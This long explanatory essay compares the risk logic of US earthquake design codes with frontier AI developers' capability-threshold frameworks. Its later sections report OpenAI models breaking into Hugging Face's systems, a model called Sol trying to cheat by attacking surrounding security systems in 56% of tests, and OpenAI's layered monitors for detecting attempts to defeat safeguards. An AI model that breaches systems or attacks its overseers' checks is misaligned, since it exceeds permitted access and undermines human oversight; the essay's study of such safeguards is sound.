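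In December 1988, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck on a known active fault in Armenia. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, it brought down hundreds of buildings and killed an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 people. The disaster helped change engineers' minds. More than 30 American engineers and scientists later spent two years on Project 97, which revised the rules for the national design maps to prevent a similar disaster if the New Madrid earthquakes of 1811–1812 or the Charleston earthquake of 1886 happened again.

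Project 97 wrote its rules for a set of recommended provisions that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) funds. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) uses these provisions to update its design standard, ASCE 7. The International Building Code adopts by reference the current edition, ASCE 7-22, *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*.

Earthquake scientists told the group the maps would need a return period of more than 2,000 years to capture a repeat of New Madrid. Engineers in the West thought it unreasonable and uneconomic to design for shaking that rare, because such shaking can be extremely strong in California. They considered about 500 years appropriate. But the group also thought a single return period for the whole country was essential for fairness and practicality.

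The compromise was to use 2,475-year shaking everywhere but cap it near active faults. The cap applied where the mapped value exceeded 150% of the shaking that the existing code used in the most active regions. In those places, engineers assumed a large "characteristic" earthquake on a known fault nearby and took the level of shaking it had a 16% chance of exceeding at the site (the 84th percentile). They approximated this as 1.5 times the median. The code used the lower of this value and the mapped one, so the scenario could only reduce the required strength.

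The scenario here caps the ground motion used in design, although people might expect a scenario rule to prepare for the worst. *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion* (Luco, Liu and Rukstales, 2017) quotes the commentary to the 1997 provisions, which defended the cap partly because it meant "less drastic changes" for coastal California. Protection there stayed close to the level under the previous code.

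Some cities in the Southeast then refused to adopt the maps, objecting that they showed shaking comparable to California's, although people believed the risk from damaging earthquakes was much higher there. In effect, the southeastern cities had to design for a lower risk than California did. Project 07 responded by replacing the uniform 2,475-year shaking with the 1% risk of collapse in 50 years. Luco and colleagues found that this lowered design shaking by as much as about 30% near New Madrid, near Charleston and in coastal Oregon. But the cap in California remained, so the risk became uniform only where the cap didn't apply.

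### Rare shaking from frequent earthquakes

Project 17, which ran from 2015 to 2018, reconsidered both the 1% target and the cap. Its final report gives a simple formula for why long return periods produce such strong shaking in California. Suppose that one fault dominates the hazard at a site and ruptures on average every RPₑ years. If a level of shaking is at percentile p for that earthquake, each rupture has a chance of 1 − p of exceeding it. Exceedances therefore occur at a rate of (1 − p)/RPₑ per year. Setting this equal to one divided by the return period of the shaking, RPₘ, gives:

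p = 1 − RPₑ / RPₘ

If the fault ruptures every 250 years, shaking with a 2,500-year return period is at the 90th percentile, because only one rupture in ten produces stronger shaking. Similarly, the 84th-percentile shaking used for the cap has a return period of RPₑ divided by 0.16, where RPₑ is the return period of the rupture.

| Average time between ruptures | Percentile of 2,500-year shaking | Return period of 84th-percentile shaking |
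|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 96th | 625 years |
| 250 years | 90th | 1,560 years |
| 500 years | 80th | 3,130 years |
| 1,000 years | 60th | 6,250 years |
| 2,000 years | 20th | 12,500 years |

The 84th-percentile scenario and the 2,500-year map give the same shaking for a fault that ruptures every 400 years. The scenario gives weaker shaking than the map for faults that rupture more often, and stronger shaking for those that rupture less often. Basing design everywhere on the scenario would therefore have raised the requirements around many faults that rarely rupture, at great expense.

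The formula is approximate. With 500 years between ruptures, it puts the 2,475-year shaking in Memphis at about the 80th percentile. A fuller USGS calculation put it at about the 70th, so a repeat of the 1811–1812 earthquakes would have about a 30% chance of exceeding it. *Seismic Hazard with Deterministic Maximum Limits* (Bradley, 2025) uses a more general version that multiplies RPₑ/RPₘ by the fault's share of the hazard. In its example, a fault that supplies 30% of the hazard gives the 94th percentile if it ruptures every 500 years and the 39th if it ruptures every 5,000.

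Members of Project 97 had doubted that shaking at the 90th percentile was realistic. They suspected that the wide range of predictions came from ground-motion models that used too few parameters. Later recordings count against this view. Calderon and Baker (2026), in *Observed Ground Motions That Exceeded Design Response Spectra*, checked 15,111 recordings from the western United States and found that 34 exceeded the uncapped risk-targeted shaking for their site and 63 exceeded the capped level. The recordings show that shaking this strong happens, but the counts can't show whether the mapped rates are right because Calderon and Baker didn't know how long each station had been operating.

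The formula also helps explain why each side could call the other's protection unfair. The design shaking has a return period of only a few hundred years at some capped sites in California, but more than 3,000 years in parts of the central United States. A building at one of the Californian sites is therefore more likely to experience shaking beyond its design level in any given year. But if the main local fault ruptures, the chance of exceeding the design level is 16% at the Californian site and considerably higher at most sites elsewhere. A family deciding where to live would care more about the yearly risk, while an official planning for the aftermath of a particular earthquake would care more about the chance of collapse in that earthquake.

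### The risk that Project 17 declined to state

Project 17 began after a dispute over new maps in the previous round of revisions. The committee responsible for the provisions and the main ASCE 7 committee both rejected the maps at first, but eventually adopted revised versions. USGS also no longer had the agreed magnitude for each fault that it needed to calculate the cap. In 2014 the seismologists who model California's faults had stopped assigning each fault a characteristic earthquake. Their new model allowed ruptures to spread across several faults and produce very large earthquakes, at low probability.

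By then USGS could calculate how much the cap raised the risk of collapse. Where the cap applied, the computed chance that an ordinary new building would collapse in 50 years was as high as 9.45% instead of 1%, or about one in 500 per year instead of one in 5,000. The 2017 paper by Luco and colleagues estimated that 11 to 12 million people lived in the capped areas and that the typical risk there was 2–3%. Along parts of the San Andreas Fault, the return period of the design shaking fell to 181 years. The cap also led to different risks at equally hazardous sites. Among sites where the 2,475-year shaking was about 3 g, twice the lowest value the cap could take, the risk of collapse ranged from 1% to 7%.

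The committee considered using a return period of about 1,250 years, which would have raised the risk to roughly 1.5% in 50 years across the country and made the cap unnecessary. But it worried about what would happen to eastern cities in a large earthquake. In Charleston and New York, the earthquake that dominates the hazard would have had about a 50% chance of exceeding the new level of shaking, at least for short buildings. The committee considered this an unacceptable increase in risk.

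Another proposal was to openly raise the risk target, but only near the active faults. Its supporters pointed out that without scientific agreement on a characteristic magnitude, choosing one was an engineering decision. That decision meant accepting more risk, so they thought engineers should choose the risk directly. In a version by Luco and colleagues, the target rose in proportion to the 2,475-year shaking, from 1% at 1.5 g to about 3% at the most hazardous sites.

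This would have changed the required strength little for most people. For more than nine-tenths of those in the capped areas, the new design shaking would have been within 20% of the old. It would have risen from 1.5 to 1.9 g in San Jose and fallen from 2.0 to 1.7 g in Los Angeles. The largest increases, of up to 70%, would have been along short stretches of the San Andreas Fault where the cap had left the highest risks. However, the risk would also have risen above 1% near New Madrid, Charleston, the Washington coast and the Wasatch Fault in Utah, where the existing rules held it to 1%.

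The committee rejected the proposal because its members were unwilling to specify a higher risk target near active faults. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, the committee preferred the risk there to be "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process", as it had been in the past. At a workshop the project held in April 2017, 32 of the 62 participants had favoured removing the caps and putting the whole country at the same risk level, while 14 were opposed and 16 didn't vote. But the participants were wary of large changes, and the alternatives never won a consensus on the committee.

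A stated target of 3% would be awkward because residents near the San Andreas Fault could ask why they should accept three times the risk of everyone else. Under the existing rule, some of them already had more than nine times the risk, but fewer people knew to ask because the code specified a scenario and did not state the risk. USGS could still calculate it because it had hazard curves for every site. A developer that used a threat scenario to choose safeguards for an AI model would also be accepting some risk, but nobody has equivalent curves for calculating it.

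The scenario does have the advantage of being easier to explain. Some committee members thought a stated magnitude on a particular fault would help people outside engineering understand how much protection the code provides. The committee therefore recommended that USGS publish a catalogue of the scenarios. This catalogue could be published alongside the computed risk of collapse, so being easy to explain isn't much of a reason to leave the risk out.

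The final rule kept the 1% target and a modified cap. It replaced characteristic earthquakes with scenarios drawn from the hazard calculation, which identifies the faults and magnitudes that contribute to the design shaking at each site. ASCE 7-22 leaves out any fault that contributes less than a tenth as much as the largest contributor. Bradley notes the irony that the scenarios now come from the probabilistic method whose results they limit. Recurrence rates therefore affect which scenarios are included, even though they don't appear in the rule.

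*Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) sets out two ways to phase out the caps, one of which is a modest nationwide increase in the risk target. In June 2025 the ASCE 7 seismic subcommittee discussed a proposal to remove the cap and raise the target from 1% to 1.5%. Mazzoni (2025) mapped the proposal's effects in *USGS-ground-motions Interactive Maps*. If shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, raising the target by half lowers the required strength by about 18%. Removing the cap would raise the required strength near the San Andreas Fault, mainly for short buildings on firm ground.

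### Risk categories

Unlike the cap, which depends on a building's location, the risk category depends on the building's use. Category I covers barns, minor storage buildings and other structures whose failure would endanger few people. Category II covers most homes, offices and shops. Category III includes schools and other buildings that hold many people or people less able to protect themselves. Category IV covers hospitals, fire stations and other facilities that a community needs after a disaster. Hazardous materials can also move a building into a higher category.

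Each category has an importance factor, which multiplies the strength that the code requires. For a short, stiff building, the sideways force it must resist is:

V = S × W × I / R

S is the design shaking as a fraction of gravity, W is the building's weight and I is the importance factor. R reduces the required force for structures that can bend and absorb energy without collapsing. With S = 1 and R = 8, an office must resist a sideways force of 12.5% of its weight, and a hospital must resist 18.75% of its weight.

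FEMA's *NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions for New Buildings and Other Structures* (2020), on which ASCE 7-22 builds, gives the intended chance of collapse if MCER shaking occurs:

| Risk category | Importance factor in ASCE 7-22 | Target chance of collapse in MCER shaking |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0 | Mostly as for category II; some structures are exempt |
| II | 1.0 | 10% |
| III | 1.25 | 5% |
| IV | 1.5 | 2.5% |

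The fragility curve used earlier has a spread of 0.6 and a 10% chance of collapse at MCER shaking. If a building's actual collapse strength rises in proportion to the required strength, a factor of 1.25 lowers that chance to 4.9%, and a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 2.5%. The targets, which are not measurements, are therefore about what the importance factors would achieve on paper. ideCAD's *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, a guide from a structural software company, lists a similar set, with 6% for category III. It describes these as notional values that express the code committee's intent and have not been validated by experience.

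After an earthquake, a hospital needs usable operating theatres as well as a standing building, so FEMA lists avoiding the loss of essential functions as a separate objective. The 2020 edition added a reliability target for this objective. On the most hazardous sites, the rules for essential buildings prohibit many structural types that have performed badly in past earthquakes and require builders to secure ceilings, pipes and electrical equipment.

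The importance factor on its own is a consequence trigger. A hospital gets a factor of 1.5 in both San Francisco and Chicago, without any estimate of how often either city has earthquakes. But the factor multiplies the mapped shaking, which does depend on such an estimate. The targets in the table also apply only once MCER shaking has occurred, and don't give the chance that it will.

Over a building's lifetime, the extra protection is smaller than the table suggests. If shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, making a building 1.5 times as strong divides its yearly collapse rate by 1.5², or 2.25. The 50-year risk of collapse is then 0.4% for a hospital, a little under half the 0.9% for an ordinary building, whereas in MCER shaking the hospital is a quarter as likely to collapse. Much of the hospital's remaining risk comes from shaking above MCER, where the extra strength makes less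 difference.

If earthquakes are three times as frequent as the map assumes, the hospital's 50-year risk becomes 1.2%, higher than the code intended for an ordinary building. A single plausible error in the recurrence rate can therefore cancel the benefit of a 50% strength margin. The margin disappears on sites with the lowest mapped shaking, because FEMA's provisions place them in Seismic Design Category A regardless of the building's risk category. Buildings there must meet general rules for structural integrity but don't have to be designed for earthquakes. A hospital on an unrecognised fault could fall into this group.

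New Zealand instead accounts for a building's importance in the shaking it is designed for. Ordinary buildings are designed for 500-year shaking and essential ones for 2,500-year shaking, which the standard treats as 1.8 times as strong. The 2004 standard also limits the design shaking using a magnitude 8.1 scenario on the Alpine Fault, the main fault of the South Island. The limit is too high to ever affect ordinary buildings, so it reduces protection only for important ones. In Otira, a small settlement close to the fault, the standard's hazard factor is 0.6 for an ordinary building. For an essential building, the limit reduces the factor from 1.08 to 0.7, so the design shaking is 17% stronger than an ordinary building's instead of 80% stronger. A draft revision from 2024 drops the limit, and Bradley supports the change.

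Dividing a continuous quantity into classes also causes problems at the boundaries. A small revision to the map can move a building into another Seismic Design Category, with different construction rules, and the next edition may move it back. The National Institute of Building Sciences describes towns that skipped editions of the code because they expected the stricter requirements to be reversed, and so missed unrelated safety improvements. The places affected included Memphis, St Louis and Charleston. Project 17 recommended putting the categories on their own map, so that a committee could leave a boundary unchanged if the change in estimated shaking was within the model's uncertainty.

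### Dams and the people downstream

Dam engineers give consequences a much larger role. When an office building collapses, it mostly harms the people in or near it, but a failed dam can flood towns many kilometres away. FEMA's dam guidelines put a dam in the high-hazard class if its failure would probably kill at least one person. The class depends on what would happen if the dam failed, so even a well-built dam above a town belongs to it. Engineers normally check such a dam against the maximum credible earthquake, the largest they think a nearby fault could reasonably produce, without considering how often it occurs.

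The Canadian Dam Association's 2007 guidelines used the expected number of deaths to set the return period of the earthquake shaking a dam should be designed for. If a failure would kill ten people or fewer, they suggested a return period of 2,500 years. This rose to 5,000 years for up to 100 deaths and 10,000 years for more than 100. If shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, the 10,000-year shaking is twice as strong as the 2,500-year shaking. A larger population downstream can therefore double the design shaking, whereas the importance factor for a hospital raises the building's required strength by only half.

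An error in the recurrence rate affects a dam's strength if engineers design for 10,000-year shaking, but not if they choose a maximum credible earthquake because many people live downstream. The International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD) accepts either approach for the most dangerous dams. New Zealand's dam guidelines call for both analyses. The scenario approach is practical where faults are well mapped. Where engineers can't assign an earthquake to an identified fault, they have to use a return period or choose a magnitude and distance arbitrarily.

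Designing a large dam for the maximum credible earthquake can be affordable because the cost falls on one structure and the design protects everyone downstream. Applying the same rule to every house near a fault that moves once in 10,000 years would cost far more per life saved. Severity is a better basis for choosing protection when only a few installations can cause severe harm.

### Why nuclear regulators moved away from scenarios

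US earthquake rules for nuclear plants were originally based on scenarios. From 1973, Appendix A to the siting regulations, 10 CFR Part 100, required designers to identify the strongest earthquakes that the region's history and geology suggested. If an earthquake could be linked to a known fault, designers assumed it would happen at the point on the fault nearest the plant. If not, they assumed it could happen anywhere in the same geological province, including next to the plant. The resulting shaking defined the safe shutdown earthquake, and the plant had to be able to shut down its reactor safely during and after it.

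The rule didn't require recurrence rates, but it did require agreement about where each earthquake could occur. For years regulators treated the 1886 Charleston earthquake as one that could recur only around Charleston. In 1982 USGS told them that it couldn't rule out similar earthquakes elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. If regulators had applied the scenario rule literally to this advice, every plant near the coast would have had to withstand a Charleston earthquake close to its site. The Livermore and EPRI hazard studies, whose disagreement led to the SSHAC process, grew out of this problem.

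A regulation that took effect in January 1997 required new applicants to address the uncertainty explicitly, for example with PSHA. Regulatory Guide 1.208, issued in 2007, went further and based the design shaking on a performance target from the engineering standard ASCE 43. The target is a frequency of one in 100,000 per year for the onset of significant permanent deformation in the plant's structures. This is a twentieth of the yearly collapse rate that the code accepts for an ordinary building, even though such deformation is far less severe than collapse.

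To find the design shaking, an engineer starts with the shaking that has a 10,000-year return period and multiplies it by a design factor:

DF = the larger of 1 and 0.6 × A^0.8

A is the 100,000-year shaking divided by the 10,000-year shaking, so it measures how much stronger shaking gets as it becomes rarer. If shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, A is 3.16 and the factor is 1.5. If the 100,000-year shaking is not much stronger than the 10,000-year shaking, the factor stays at 1. A plant therefore gets a larger margin in a region where rare earthquakes are much stronger than common ones.

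ASCE 43 also has consequence classes. For its three most demanding seismic categories, the target frequencies are one in 10,000, one in 25,000 and one in 100,000 per year. Engineers choose the category by how much harm a failure would do, and the calculation then depends on the hazard curve. The nuclear industry, where a single failure could perhaps do the most harm, thus ended up with rules that rely more on probability. The industry could do this because it paid for years of site studies and expert panels, and because seismologists had some evidence to give them. But no earthquake record is nearly long enough to measure a frequency of one in 100,000 per year, so much of the result still depends on the models.

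### The dispute over the two methods

Some critics thought this move towards probability was a mistake. Ellis Krinitzsky, an American engineering geologist, argued that seismologists didn't know recurrence rates well enough to base the design of critical structures on them, and that averaging expert opinions didn't produce knowledge. He wanted engineers to find the largest credible earthquake and design for its shaking. Giuliano Panza, an Italian seismologist, and his colleagues developed a method they call neo-deterministic, in which they simulate the shaking from many possible earthquakes and take the largest value at each site, however rare the earthquake that would cause it.

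Their argument is strongest where the record is short. For a magnitude 7.5 earthquake 20 km from a dam, the predicted shaking is the same whether the fault ruptures every 500 years or every 5,000. An engineer who doesn't trust either figure can still design the dam for that shaking. PSHA would give quite different answers for the two rates, and the weights experts assign to them might determine the result.

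But a scenario analyst still has to choose which faults to count, how large an earthquake to assume and how much of the possible shaking to cover. Bradley shows how much the last choice matters at Otira. For a large rupture of the Alpine Fault next to the site, the peak acceleration is about 0.75 g at the median, 1.22 g at the 84th percentile and 1.99 g at the 98th. According to the New Zealand hazard model, the yearly chance of exceeding these values varies by a factor of about 15. Bradley sees no theoretical reason to prefer the 84th percentile, which is one standard deviation above the mean of the logarithm of the acceleration.

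Krinitzsky argued that the 84th percentile of shaking from a maximum credible earthquake covers the variability in the data. Calderon and Baker say that their recordings clearly refute this. Even if the method were entirely right, one site in six should experience shaking above the 84th percentile when the scenario happens, so some exceedances are expected and the level cannot cover all the variability. The 84th percentile could still be a sensible compromise between safety and cost, but then it needs to be defended as one.

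Choosing the wrong faults can cause a worse error. Three earthquakes exceeded the 500-year design level in central Christchurch in 2010 and 2011. None was on a fault mapped in the hazard model, so a scenario analysis limited to known faults would have missed them all. PSHA at least allowed for earthquakes on unmapped faults. Magnitudes are also uncertain. Off Wellington, the average magnitude contributing to the hazard from the Hikurangi plate boundary is 8.25, but the model includes ruptures up to 9.6. A scenario can also be too small because nobody considers a larger one credible, as happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

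Robin McGuire, whose 1976 computer program made PSHA widely usable, argued in 2001 that the best method depends on the decision. Setting design levels, deciding whether to strengthen old buildings and pricing insurance all involve comparing costs with the frequency of damage, which requires probabilities. A scenario is more useful to emergency planners because they need to know which roads and hospitals would be out of action on the same day. They couldn't work out how many hospitals would fail together from the yearly rate of shaking at each one.

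The engineering seismologist Julian Bommer went further in a 2002 paper, whose title calls the opposition between the methods "an exaggerated and obstructive dichotomy". Choosing the 84th percentile is a judgement about probability, and users of PSHA routinely identify the earthquakes that contribute most to their results. He is right that the calculations overlap, but combining them doesn't settle the two camps' disagreement about whether a very rare earthquake should count for less than a common one of the same size.

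Even the strictest scenario rules have needed some limit on how rare an event they cover. Under Appendix A, a fault was "capable" if it had moved at or near the surface at least once in the past 35,000 years, or repeatedly in the past 500,000. A fault that last moved 30,000 years ago could determine the design of a nuclear plant, while one that moved once, 40,000 years ago, generally could not. Such a cutoff is a crude, two-valued estimate of how often a fault moves. It is easier to apply than a full estimate and harder to manipulate, but engineers still have to date the last movement, and someone has to choose the cutoff.

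## How AI companies tie safeguards to capability thresholds

AI developers also use cutoffs, but they apply them to what a model can do. A model can gain new abilities in a few weeks of training, while a fault stays much the same as engineers study it. Developers therefore have to judge each major new model against the cutoffs, and for the most dangerous abilities they have to do so before training ends.

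### From a severe harm to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI then looks for abilities that could lead to harm on that scale. It sets thresholds for an ability only if it can measure the ability and there is a plausible path from the ability to the harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021.

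Three areas met OpenAI's criteria for capability thresholds: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons did not, partly because nobody can fully study the risks without access to classified information. OpenAI put them on a list for further research, although it expects nuclear risks to be more severe than radiological ones. A dangerous ability can therefore lack a threshold because no good test for it exists. Earthquake hazard models have the same weakness when they leave out a fault that nobody has mapped.

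The company next describes the ability that defines each threshold. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model. A score that meets a preset pass mark indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. Experts can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory trials. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better ways to use it.

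A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group compares the test results with the threshold. The results inform its decision but don't determine it. If a model has reached High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model has reached Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development.

To choose safeguards, OpenAI's staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a score that would be good enough. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

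The severity of the possible harm and a model's capabilities determine whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Probability matters only later, when judging whether the safeguards are good enough. At that stage OpenAI considers how likely severe harm still is, but it has set no limit on that likelihood.

### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026. After several days of testing Astra, then an unreleased model, the company concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical in this area if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out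 a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Instead, it introduced stricter security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

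OpenAI also extended its monitoring. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), simple detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token (small unit of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power and look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

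OpenAI already required this monitoring when models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. From August 7, the requirement covered all tool use by Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstated this as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work takes 100 units of computing, monitoring takes another 20, or a sixth of the total, and this total excludes computing that OpenAI doesn't monitor. The 20% figure is for the whole monitoring system, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for the August 7 extension.

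The threshold was only one cause of OpenAI's delays. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than Sol. While taking it, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

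In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

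The case is good evidence that a capability threshold can affect a company's behaviour. Before it was sure, OpenAI said publicly that its model might be dangerous, and accepted disadvantages as a result. But it also decided for itself what would count as a Critical standard, within weeks of needing one. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it had not done so when it confirmed Astra.

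Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework; OpenAI said it would "evolve" it. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9, and the April 2025 version appears to be the latest published. Some of the rules have appeared elsewhere. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a major training run, and mentioned that a framework to codify them was in preparation. The post called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections for each stage, from isolated test environments during research to defences against misuse after release. Readers have to piece together what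 OpenAI now requires of a Critical model from these posts.

### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was closer to a building code. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The models of the time were at ASL-2. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at ASL-3 and need a fixed set of stronger protections. If these weren't ready, Anthropic was to pause.

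The 2023 policy also included a safety margin. A model that passed the tests was meant to stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective training computation. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

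In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. The protections included filters that blocked dangerous biological and chemical conversations, and limits on how fast data could leave the servers holding the model, so that stealing it would take longer. An earthquake engineer would similarly have to take precautions against a potentially dangerous fault if nobody had managed to date its last movement.

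This rule works as long as a developer can establish that most models have not crossed the threshold. By February 2026 that was becoming difficult for another threshold, the automation of AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

Later that month, version 3 replaced most of the fixed levels. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, it gives Anthropic's own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations call on a developer to make a "strong argument" that its model is safe in the relevant respect. For known weapons, the developer should argue that using or stealing the model will not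 make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify that risk. The ASL-3 protections remain as a minimum that the company plans to maintain or improve.

Anthropic had two reasons for the change. It could not say in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would then be enough. It also argued that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

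The first reason is strong, because a list of safeguards written in 2023 would have been a guess about models nobody had seen. But an outsider could check whether a company had installed the safeguards on a list much more easily than whether its argument was strong. Anthropic recognises this problem and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

Google DeepMind still bases its framework on capability thresholds. The September 2025 version defines "critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse and for the automation of AI research. The company runs tests designed to give an early warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company prepares and reviews a safety case before release. For research automation, it also requires a reviewed safety case before large-scale internal use.

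### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, although it did not consider any released model to have met it. The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

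Doubling the rate of progress squares the improvement made in a year. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective, for a ninefold improvement. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is higher still. One way to meet it is for a generation's worth of improvement to take a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for several months.

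*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's finding through drafts of its stock market prospectus. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On November 9, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

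The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. Including expectations makes sense because test scores show how fast research was going some months earlier, so a company that waited for them might strengthen its safeguards after the danger had begun. METR, an independent evaluator that had reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

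The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it withheld some of its forecasts as commercially sensitive. The level of shaking that a building code requires engineers to design for is also a forecast, but USGS publishes the hazard curves behind it. An engineer in Memphis who thinks the assumed rate of New Madrid earthquakes is too high can redo the calculation with a lower one.

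Meeting the threshold also has less effect than it would have under a fixed-level policy. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and detailed logging of all critical AI development, with AI systems searching the logs for signs of trouble. It also plans better internal testing of its safeguards, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. None of these plans requires it to stop training, although it may still choose to. In November it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

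### The frameworks beside a seismic code

Most parts of an AI framework have a counterpart in a seismic code:

| Part | Seismic code | AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| How bad a failure would be | A risk category for every building | A definition of severe or catastrophic harm |
| What the protection must withstand | Mapped shaking or a scenario earthquake | A described attacker, or a model acting against its instructions |
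| Required protection | A calculated force, plus construction rules | Types of safeguards, or a strong argument for safety |
| Chance of failure in that event | A target, such as 10% for an ordinary building | No figure |

The severity definition in an AI framework has a smaller role than a building's risk category, which is usually obvious from the plans. It determines which abilities get a threshold. After that, the strength of the safeguards depends mainly on how capable the model is. The frameworks have no importance factor that increases protection in a fixed proportion as the possible harm grows. OpenAI associates Critical biological ability with millions of deaths, perhaps a thousand times the minimum for severe harm, but it has not said how much more reliable the safeguards should be.

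Capability thresholds more closely resemble scenario earthquakes. An engineer might design a dam for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake 20 km away, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is similarly specific. In its scenario, a team has, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The scenario doesn't depend on how often such a team makes an attempt, just as the dam scenario doesn't depend on how often such an earthquake occurs.

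AI companies' policies resemble earthquake codes least in how they specify the protection itself. Earthquake codes use a formula to convert the design shaking into a force that a building's frame must resist. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is like requiring a new building to be at least as strong as a particular older one. The company can test both versions of the filters, but whether matching the first is sufficient depends on how good it was. When Anthropic introduced the classifiers in 2025, it reported that they cut the success rate of its automated attempts to trick a model from 86% to 4.4%.

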